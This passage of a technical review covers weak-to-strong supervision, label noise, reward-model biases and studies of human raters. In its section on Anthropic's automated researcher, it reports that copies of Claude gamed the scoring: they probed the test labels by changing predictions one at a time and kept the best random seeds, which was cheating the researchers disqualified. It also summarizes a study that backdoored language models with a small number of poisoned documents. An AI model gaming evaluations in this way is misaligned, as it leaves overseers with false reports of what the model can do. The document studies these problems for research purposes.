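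For yes-or-no questions, this is largely another way of describing higher accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time, and a student repeats 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The student's accuracy is

$$0.7\times0.95 + 0.3\times0.4 = 78.5\%.$$

If a larger student repeats only 40% of the wrong answers, its accuracy rises to 84.5%. The agreement results are therefore not independent evidence that size protects a student from its supervisor's mistakes. They do show that, in these experiments, the larger models' extra knowledge mattered more than their greater ability to imitate.

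Every student still copied many of its supervisor's mistakes. A perfect student would agree with this supervisor 70% of the time, because the supervisor is right 70% of the time. The real students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that.

They also learned some of these mistakes quickly. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student was learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes and repeating them on new inputs. Repeated exposure to the same wrong labels can't explain the decline, because it began before the student had seen any training example twice.

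Stopping training at the best moment, which takes correct labels to identify, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. On language tasks, choosing the moment with the supervisor's labels achieved only about a third of that gain. As in the length grader example, validation on those labels favoured versions of the student that had already learned some of the supervisor's habits.

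Larger students copied fewer mistakes overall but lost accuracy during training. Both can happen because a large student starts with more knowledge, so it can pick up some of its supervisor's mistakes and still finish with fewer of them than a small student. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models in 2024, describes this as a contest between evidence and prior belief. The labels fit the supervisor's behaviour better than they fit the truth, but pretraining biases the student towards the truth. More labels can gradually outweigh that bias.

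If so, a very capable student might do best with very few labels. In one test, Burns and colleagues put five of the supervisor's labels in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. For the largest students, this worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, or better. The result fits Demski's proposal to limit the supervisor's total influence. However, the models may have seen similar tasks in pretraining, which would make prompting look better than it is.

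### Letting the student disagree

The most successful change on language tasks was a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for trusting its own verdict. Let $f_w$ be the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and let $\hat f$ be the student's current verdict, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. Instead of training towards $f_w$, the student trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)f_w + \alpha\hat f.$$

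The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The rounding threshold is adjusted so that half of the rounded predictions in each batch are yes, which matches the balanced data sets.

Suppose the supervisor puts the probability of yes at 20%, but the student leans towards yes. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 20%. With $\alpha=0.75$, the target is $0.25\times0.2+0.75=80\%$, so the student can keep its answer.

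With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Most of the improvement came from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct labels more often than it matched the supervisor's labels it had trained on.

The method relies on the student's existing predictions, so it also reinforces any mistakes the student already makes. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary training. If the student and supervisor make the same mistake, neither part of the target corrects it.

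Standard remedies for noisy labels did much less. In early tests, Burns and colleagues saw no significant improvement from stronger weight decay, low-rank updates or a loss designed to tolerate label noise. Adding random errors to the supervisor's labels made the supervisor harder to imitate early in training but brought no lasting gain. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of its labels were right, but not when about 70% to 80% were. Burns and colleagues did not tune these methods carefully, but the weak results are unsurprising because the methods are meant to remove scattered exceptions, and the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern.

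Different methods helped on the other tasks. In chess, having the smallest model supervise the largest through two models of intermediate size, each supervising the next, worked better than having it do so directly. Using intermediate models brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. For reward models, first training the student to predict the text of the chatbot replies, without the ratings, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

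Fine-tuning a student model on its supervisor's flawed labels can make the right answers easier to read from the student's internal features, even while it teaches the student to repeat some of the supervisor's mistakes. On some of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the original model's features was right 72% of the time. After the model was fine-tuned on the flawed labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time, close to the 82% of a model fine-tuned entirely on correct labels.

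### The same error rate with different mistakes

The closest experiment to a comparison between a supervisor who mis-clicks and one who grades by length is in an appendix to the OpenAI paper. Burns and colleagues extracted the features that a model from the GPT-4 family computed for a set of science questions. The student was a linear classifier that could use all the features, while its supervisors could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000.

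Each of these supervisors was a simpler version of the student, so the student could in principle reproduce all of its supervisor's labels. It ended up hardly more accurate than those labels. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with random flips at the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random flips to the labels of the supervisor with 300 features. The student finished close to that supervisor's original accuracy, which means it filtered out the flips but inherited the supervisor's own mistakes. The projection argument in the previous section predicts this.

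They then fine-tuned whole language models on several sets of labels that had the same error rate but errors in different places. PGR varied widely between the sets. The table describes three of the cases.

| Where the labels were wrong | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Where a small model erred | The student often improved at first, then learned the mistakes |
| On the longest prompts | The student learned the mistakes much faster |
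| At random | The student often kept improving and did not learn the mistakes |

The labels that were wrong on the longest prompts resemble the length grader's, except that they were wrong in both directions.

A harsher set of labels was wrong on the inputs where a strong model, trained on correct labels, was right and most confident. A student's knowledge should be most useful on those inputs, but it could help the student either overrule the labels or learn their pattern, which is to give the opposite answer when the answer is obvious.

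In the most extreme test, the researchers included the supervisor's label in every prompt, stating whether the answer was correct, and asked the student for its own opinion. The student only had to copy that label to match its training data.

| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the supervisor's label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
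| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The models still had all their knowledge from pretraining, but it barely affected their answers once copying was easy. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, so its average doesn't show how much its effect varied. Although no real supervisor writes its verdict into the question, the experiment shows that a student can know the right answer and learn to give the supervisor's answer instead.

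### Whether the size trend would hold for human supervisors

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervision. The GPT-4 models were not specifically trained to predict the mistakes of smaller language models, but future models will probably learn from an enormous amount of human writing and become very good at predicting what people think and say. Larger students might then imitate human supervisors more closely than smaller ones do, reversing the trend in the OpenAI experiments.

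A model that can imitate people won't necessarily do so, since pretraining also teaches it a great deal about the truth. The experiment that put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt shows what can happen when imitation is the easier option, but it doesn't measure how easy human raters are to imitate.

Burns and colleagues share Demski's concern that training may only draw out what people have already written, since the pretraining data probably included science questions like the ones in these tests. The image experiment partly eases this concern, because its student models had never seen a classification label before AlexNet supervised them.

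Human supervisors also tend to make more mistakes on hard problems than on easy ones. To study this, Burns and colleagues trained models on only easy chess puzzles, with correct labels. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Removing the problems that people can't judge may therefore not be enough, at least in chess.

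### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

EleutherAI reproduced the basic effect in other models. It had a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise one with 8 billion on 25 language data sets. All the models were nearly perfect on four of these, and the student beat its supervisor on each of the other 21. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the difference could be due to chance. EleutherAI estimated that the two models were in a range of sizes where OpenAI had also seen little benefit from that loss.

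To explain why students gain more on some tasks than others, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much a supervisor's mistakes overlap with those of the untrained student. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

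Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of questions. If they instead agree on 84%, their overlap is $(0.84-0.68)/(1-0.68)=0.5$. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

The experiment used the confidence loss to train 12 pairs of models on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. The table gives the averages over all 180 runs.

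| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student after training on correct labels | 86.3% |

These averages correspond to a PGR of about 46%. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's (the correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85). Much of that correlation may arise because a student that starts out bad at a task has more room to improve and also disagrees more with a supervisor already trained on the task. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which is still clearly different from zero but makes overlap a much weaker predictor.

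The students also learned things from their supervisors that correct labels had not taught them. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42% of the time. When only the student trained on correct labels was right, the weakly supervised student was right 72% of the time. A student that ignored its supervisor would filter out more mistakes but would lose what it gained from the supervisor's correct answers. The ceiling in the PGR formula is therefore not a strict limit. A student that correctly answered every question that either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels got right would have an average accuracy of about 89%.

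Models' mistakes may overlap more as the models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, matching each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate groups had more mistakes in common. This doesn't directly show that small supervisors are becoming more like their larger students, because the models in each comparison were about equally capable. But if they are, students will gain less from weak supervision, as Charikar and colleagues' result on misfit also suggests.

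### Claude's search for better methods

Much of the later work tries to identify which of the supervisor's labels a student should learn from. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a classifier to recognize questions the student could already answer, and replaced the supervisor's labels on those questions with the student's own. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label is right, and trains the student only on the labels with the highest estimates.

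In 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude search for methods of training a strong model with a weak supervisor. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum and the tools to run experiments (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Claude reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

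That score probably overstates how well the method would work on new data. The copies of Claude could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which gave them indirect access to the correct labels. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the highest-scoring result. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but repeatedly selecting results on the same test set can inflate scores even without cheating.

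Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging solutions to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code. The coding score was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgements, which were much less accurate for code.

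One method also failed to transfer to a much larger model. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system and preference data, it improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. The summary describes it as Claude's most effective method, but the full account identifies it as a different one, which had scored 0.78 on the original task. So the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale.

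The method that Anthropic did test estimates the supervisor's error rates separately for different kinds of input, much like $\rho_+(x)$ and $\rho_-(x)$ from the start of this report. It works roughly as follows:

1. The untrained student judges each pair of replies several times, with different wording and with the replies in both orders. This gives an initial probability for each answer.
2. A statistical model estimates how often the supervisor errs, depending on how confident the supervisor is and how steady the student's judgements are.
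3. Bayes' rule combines the two into a new label.
4. The student trains on the new labels, its improved judgements replace the initial ones, and the process repeats.

Suppose the student gives one reply a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers the other. If the supervisor errs 10% of the time on such inputs, the probability that the student's choice is better falls to $0.07/(0.07+0.27)$, or about 21%, which favors the supervisor's choice. If the supervisor errs 40% of the time, the probability is $0.28/(0.28+0.18)$, or about 61%, which still favors the student's. On Anthropic's production data, the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

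This method could correct the length grader if the untrained student classifies long wrong answers as wrong. If the student also prefers long answers, it agrees with the grader, and the method treats the grader's mistakes as reliable labels.

Another of Claude's methods, which scored 0.75, looks more vulnerable to simple biases. It mainly keeps examples whose labels are easy to predict from the student's internal features and match the labels of similar examples. This tends to remove scattered mistakes, but it would probably keep the length grader's mistakes, because similar examples get the same wrong labels.

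Nobody has reported testing Claude's methods on a supervisor like that. In all three tasks, the mistakes came from a small language model, and the student often knew enough to correct them. During the search, Claude also needed scores based on correct labels to see which methods were working. Developers supervising a model on problems that nobody can judge would have no such scores, so they would have to rely on methods found on easier problems.

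### Tests with human labels

Nobody seems to have repeated OpenAI's experiment with human supervisors and student models of many sizes. The closest study, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), compares human labels with labels that a model produces for itself. The method starts by labelling a few examples at random, then adds and revises labels so that the pretrained model can predict each one from the others. The labels must also be logically consistent, so two different answers to a maths problem can't both be labelled correct. The model then trains on the finished set.

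One test was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time on the test questions. The model reached 80% with its own labels, about the same as with correct ones, and did worse with human labels in its prompt. This is weak evidence about whether models imitate human mistakes, because there were only 48 human-labelled training examples and 53.8% of the labels were right, barely better than chance. Even if all the mistakes were random, the $1/(1-2r)^2$ rule implies that a student would need roughly 170 times as many of these labels as correct ones.

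On a set of chatbot comparisons, training on the model's own labels also gave better results than training on human labels. Each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority verdict of four people. A student could therefore score higher by ignoring individual raters' quirks, but not by correcting a bias that most raters share, because the corrected answers would count as mistakes.

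*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a similar advantage for labels from a small model. Students with 1.3 billion parameters scored 64.4 after training on human preferences and 65.9 after training on labels from a model with 125 million parameters. They scored 67.7 after training on only the 30% of labels that the small model was most confident about. The small model's labels may have worked better because it had averaged out some of the raters' random mistakes. The score measures agreement with a "gold" reward, so it can't reveal biases that reward shares.

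Dropping human labels altogether doesn't always work, because a model can't infer every preference its supervisor has. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The method that had worked well on maths and truthfulness did no better than chance, because nothing in the poems indicated this preference. A student model would need labels to learn it, but the labels alone would not distinguish a genuine preference for poems about the sun from a grader's bad habit.

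## Random and rule-following errors in language model training data

The students in the weak-to-strong experiments had already learned a lot before training on their supervisors' labels. Models trained from scratch have no such knowledge, so they test more cleanly whether training itself favours correct answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one.

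Some models were trained on random errors, where one step had a plausible but wrong result, such as $2x + 11$ instead of $2x + 15$. Others were trained on errors that followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$. A model can learn what mistakes the false rule produces, but it can't predict whether the next solution will be right or wrong, because half the solutions are wrong regardless of the problem.

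### Counting every wrong answer

Researchers often test such models by checking whether they give a correct answer more probability than one wrong answer. This test makes models look more truthful than they are when the mistake can take many forms. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, and half the training answers to such problems are correct while the rest are spread evenly over 12 possible wrong answers. A model that only copies these frequencies, and hasn't memorized which mistake came with this problem, gives 15 a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4.2%. Compared with any single wrong answer, 15 gets $50/(50+4.2)$, or 92%, of the probability, even though the wrong answers together are as probable as the correct one.

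Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions the generator could have produced for each problem:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

A model that copies frequencies gets exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the mistake can take. The table shows the results for the four smaller models. Its middle column compares the correct solution only with the wrong one that appeared in training.

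| Parameters | Random errors, all wrong solutions | Random errors, one wrong solution | One false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share of the probability was 9 points above the frequency-copying level, while the comparison with one wrong solution suggested almost 28. The smallest models gave the correct solution a low share because they had not learned the mathematics well and spread probability over many wrong solutions, not because they preferred wrong answers. Even in a related test with no errors in the training data, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution only 64% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model.

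The correct solutions lost their whole advantage when the errors followed a consistent false rule. Shares were slightly below 50% mostly because the false rule's solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 47% and 49%.

A second set of problems, each of which appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, gave similar results for the largest model, 59.4% with random errors and 50.1% with a false rule. In this version, the advantage over random errors appeared at 12 million parameters and hardly grew after 26 million.

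### Is the extra nine points a preference for truth?

A share above 50% could also arise because the measure leaves out wrong solutions that the generator could not have written. Suppose a model puts 50% probability on the correct solution, 35% on mistakes the generator could make, and 15% on mistakes it never makes. The share is then $50/(50+35)$, or 59%, without any preference for truth.

Another of Krestnikov's experiments makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Its models were trained on one, two or four random errors for every correct solution, so copying those frequencies would give correct solutions shares of 50%, 33% and 20%. The measured shares, for solutions of equal length, were 57%, 41% and 31%. If misplaced probability explained the 57%, the same proportion would give about 40% with two errors and 25% with four. That fits the result for two errors but not for four, though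 each result is an average of only two training runs.

The number of different mistakes probably matters more in practice than this small advantage. With random errors, the correct answer can be the most probable one even when its share is 50%, by the earlier majority-label argument. With one false rule, the correct answer and the false one are nearly tied. Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions, always choosing the most probable next character. The model trained on random errors solved 53% of problems, and the one trained on a false rule solved 36%.

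A similar test on ordinary prose also found that models did not favor the truth when the false version was consistent. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and changed the names in half of the training text by a fixed scheme, so that every "France" in that half became "Japan". The models preferred the true version of new paragraphs only 46% to 49% of the time.

### Mistakes that follow a cue

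A supervisor's mistakes can vary from one input to the next and still be predictable. Krestnikov tested this by using the last digit of one of the numbers in each problem to pick the wrong answer from a fixed list. The models in this experiment had at least 418 million parameters, used a newer architecture and answered problems they had not seen in training. The table gives the correct solution's share, measured against the same set of possible mistakes in every row except the one for the single false rule.

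| Wrong answers in training | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Chosen by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

A predictable cue lowered the correct solution's probability from above the frequency-copying level to below it, but the models did not come to favour the wrong answer. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution was nearly twice as probable as the wrong answer the cue pointed to. The averages imply roughly 43% for the correct solution, 24% for the cue's answer and 32% for the other wrong answers. A model that had learned the cue perfectly would give 50% each to the correct solution and the cue's answer, so these models had learned it only partly.

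Krestnikov notes that the low share could mean that the models were less confident in the correct arithmetic rather than that they shifted towards the false answers. The training sets also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic. Rerunning the experiment on identical problems and recording the probabilities themselves, not just their ratios, could help separate these explanations.

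None of the three rows shows more filtering as the models grow. From 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share against random errors stayed between 54% and 57%. These figures don't continue the curve from the smaller models, because the architecture and the test are different. On this test, an older design with 413 million parameters reached 51%, while the newer one with 418 million reached 57%. All of these models trained on the same amount of text, less than one pass through the data, so the experiment doesn't show what a larger model would do with more training.

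Harder cues had less effect. When the wrong answer depended on two or three digits, the share was about 48% to 49%. When it depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, the models never learned the pattern, and the results resembled those for random errors even at 3.08 billion parameters. Larger students can in principle learn subtler mistakes, but a sevenfold increase in size was not enough for them to learn this one.

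### An exception, and three withdrawn claims

The exception was a false rule that added the same fixed number to the result of the first multiplication in every derivation and left the other steps unchanged. The correct solution's share was 63% at 3.5 million parameters and 56% at 86 million, and it was above 50% in every run, even though the wrong solution was completely predictable and the two solutions were the same length. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The correct solution's advantage was smaller in the larger models, so this result doesn't support the idea that larger models filter errors better.

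The rule was part of an experiment on whether models filter complicated falsehoods more strongly than simple ones. Each version of the rule added an offset from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the one wrong solution in the training data, the correct solution's share at 86 million parameters rose steadily from 56% to 72% as the table grew. Counting all the possible wrong solutions removed the trend, giving shares of 56%, 52%, 53% and 51%.

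An earlier version of the paper claimed that models prefer truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. Its main evidence was that models preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairs when each type of problem had one false rule, but in 79% when each problem used one of two false rules at random. The correct solution's share of the total probability was 48% in both cases. The preference rose only because the two rules divided the wrong answers' probability between them. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, along with claims that consistent errors push the share below chance and that the preference for truth appears at every model size.

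### Copying the frequency of mistakes

In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text in which some of the tokens it had to predict were random. They drew new random tokens for every batch, so the model couldn't memorize them. They then measured the model's loss on clean text. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct next token.

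If a share $e$ of the training tokens is random, a model that reproduces the token frequencies in its training data multiplies the probability of each correct token by about $1-e$, so its loss rises by about $-\ln(1-e)$. The table compares this prediction with the results for models trained for the same number of steps.

| Random tokens | Measured rise in loss | Rise from copying frequencies |
|---|---|---|
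| 9% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 23% | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 33% | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Peng and Jin call the model remarkably resilient. This fairly describes what it learned about language, since even a perfect model of the noisy text would have most of the added loss. But the model also learned how often random tokens appear. If half of its training tokens were random, it would produce a random token about half the time when sampled at temperature 1, but far less often if it always chose the most likely token.

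Peng and Jin also compared random and consistent errors in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. With a third of the labels wrong, accuracy was 89% if the wrong labels were random and 88% if each class always received the same wrong label. With half of the labels wrong, the figures were 85% and 41%. Peng and Jin attribute the drop to 41% to consistent errors being harder to average out. At 50%, though, each class's correct label is no more common than its fixed wrong one.

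### Scattered and concentrated errors in fine-tuning

Concentrated errors can be harmful well before they outnumber correct labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned an encoder, a model that reads a text and picks from a list of options instead of writing an answer. It had about 395 million parameters and learned tasks such as sending a customer's message to the right department. A larger language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels.

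Khan and Misri replaced some of the labels with either a random wrong option or the wrong option that earlier versions of the encoder were most likely to choose. They trained a simple classifier on the same labels, using counts of words and short strings of characters. The table shows accuracy on 1,065 new examples.

| Wrong labels | Encoder | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | 85.9% |
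| 10% random | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20% random | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40% random | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20% tempting | 79.4% | 75.8% |

With 20% of the labels wrong, tempting errors reduced the encoder's accuracy by more than twice as much as random errors did. Khan and Misri estimate that the training set with tempting errors was equivalent to only about 455 unaltered examples, compared with about 1,100 with random errors. The correct label was still the most common one for every option, so a flexible student with unlimited labels would have lost no accuracy in either case.

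The pretrained encoder was more robust than the simple classifier, especially to random errors. At 20% noise, it lost about half as much accuracy as the classifier when the errors were random, but about three quarters as much when they were tempting. This fits the idea that prior knowledge helps less with mistakes the model is already prone to make, but it isn't strong evidence because each noisy result for the encoder comes from one training run. Khan and Misri also used the test examples to identify the tempting options, which may exaggerate the damage. They tested only one size of encoder and did not measure whether it memorized the wrong labels.

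Labels from real language models probably contain both kinds of error. A model from another family disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of the test examples. In 33 of those cases it had chosen among several named options, and it picked the tempting one 16 times, compared with about nine expected by chance. The count fell to 11 when Khan and Misri excluded all the disputed examples before deciding which options were tempting.

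The number of possible mistakes may also explain why wrong labels seemed to hurt Qwen2 more than wrong translations did in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*. Wrong labels sharply reduced its accuracy on judging reviews, but replacing 40% of the French translations in its training data with unrelated sentences only lowered its translation score from 44.8 to 42.7. Each review has just one possible wrong label, while the unrelated sentences were all different and gave the model no alternative rule to learn. The two scores measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

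Long answers also differ from simple labels because a solution can be mostly right even when its final answer is wrong. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a larger model's solutions, all of which reached wrong final answers. A student with 2 billion parameters then solved 19% of a set of competition problems, compared with 17% after training on correct solutions written by people. A student with 9 billion parameters solved 32% and 30%, respectively. Many of the wrong solutions contained sound steps, and the researchers argue that the solutions' style was also easier for the students to learn. Training on solutions that were flawed throughout lowered the smaller student's score to 8%.

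### When more correct data does not help

More data can make random errors almost harmless. Peng and Jin trained an image classifier on about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Giving half of the photographs random wrong labels lowered its accuracy only from 74% to 71%, with the same amount of training. On a small subset with ten classes, accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, even though they trained the classifier longer to compensate for the wrong labels.

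Correct data may not dilute consistent errors in the same way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few deliberately corrupted documents, which all taught the same abnormal response to the same rare cue. The larger models saw proportionally more clean text, so 250 corrupted documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Those 250 documents had a similar effect at every model size, while 100 were not enough at any size.

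The share of errors did matter in Krestnikov's experiments. The smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed a false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. The share probably mattered there because correct and false solutions covered the same kinds of problem, whereas almost none of the clean text in the experiments by Souly and colleagues contained the cue, so it gave the models little evidence against the pattern. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the greater amount of clean text in their training data.

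The length grader's mistakes are similar in this respect. Adding a million correctly graded short answers would reduce the grader's overall error rate to almost nothing, but a student that can recognize long answers would still learn to pass them all. To change that, the training data would need correctly graded long answers.

Continued training on clean text weakened the pattern somewhat in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so the effect may not be permanent. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the number of documents needed may not stay nearly constant for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour. The documents were far more consistent than most supervisors' mistakes, and a less regular pattern might take more examples to learn.

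## Human supervisors' mistakes and the reward models trained on them

People who check an AI's answers on subjects they don't know well tend to err in the AI's favour. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each judge 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before making a final judgement. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

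Participants with the suggestions were right on 73% of the questions, and those without them were right on 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all its answers.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants on average still became more confident in its answer after their research, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. The suggestions didn't help much. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 got wrong would point a non-expert towards the right answer, which may be why.

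Participants also tended to struggle with the same questions. In a statistical model of how much probability they gave the correct answer, questions varied about three times as much as participants did (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29, in log odds). If the mistakes had only been mis-clicks, there would have been almost no difference between questions. Some questions were harder, but part of the pattern is probably due to participants trusting the same wrong answers. A student that can predict what GPT-4 would say could then predict many of these mistakes, and training on the participants' verdicts would reward GPT-4's existing errors.

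An influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues seemed more encouraging. People who talked to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, they found that on factual questions participants did best when they didn't question the chatbot at all, and worse the longer they talked to it. This suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. Someone who knows half the answers and otherwise defers to a model that is right 75% of the time would score 87.5% without catching any of the model's mistakes on the questions they don't know. This advantage over the model alone shrinks as the questions get harder and people know fewer of the answers.

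The freelancers were not experts, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or better ways of checking answers.

### Length, lists, tone and agreement

When raters choose between two chatbot replies, there is usually no answer key. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 such choices from a data set behind many open reward models. When only one reply used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

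The replies could have differed in other ways too, so those figures don't show that the lists or the jargon caused the choices. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. They chose the more agreeable version only about half the time, and across all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was slightly negative (−0.12). For reward models trained on the original data set, the correlation was +0.36.

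The evidence on whether raters favor replies that agree with the user is mixed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analyzed older preference data and found that replies matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred. The effect may depend on the question or on whether raters share the user's opinion.

*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may judge two replies by their length, tone or formatting without reading both carefully. It attributes many biases in such data to ordinary human judgement rather than labelling errors, which makes them hard to prevent during collection.

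### Biases that raters share

Raters can make their choices independently and still share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that prolonged stress at work could lead raters to favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. In their illustrative example, stress affects 20% of choices and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to pick such a reply, so the overall rate rises by $0.2 \times 15 = 3$ points. Hiring more raters does not reduce this increase.

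A separate problem is that correlation between raters lowers the effective number of votes. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and choices within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their votes carry only as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among the people who rate chatbots.

### How choices become scores

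A reward model gives each reply a score $r$. The standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater chooses reply A over reply B:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters choose A with probability $p$, the score difference that matches is

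$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose replies A and B are equally good, so raters would choose each 50% of the time and the difference between their scores would be zero. If A contains a cue that raters like, such as a confident opening line, and they choose A 53% of the time, the difference becomes $\ln(0.53/0.47)$, or about 0.12. If the cue has the same effect everywhere, the reward model can fit the choices by adding 0.12 to the score of every reply that contains it. A reply with the cue that would otherwise beat one without it 80% of the time then wins about 82% of the time.

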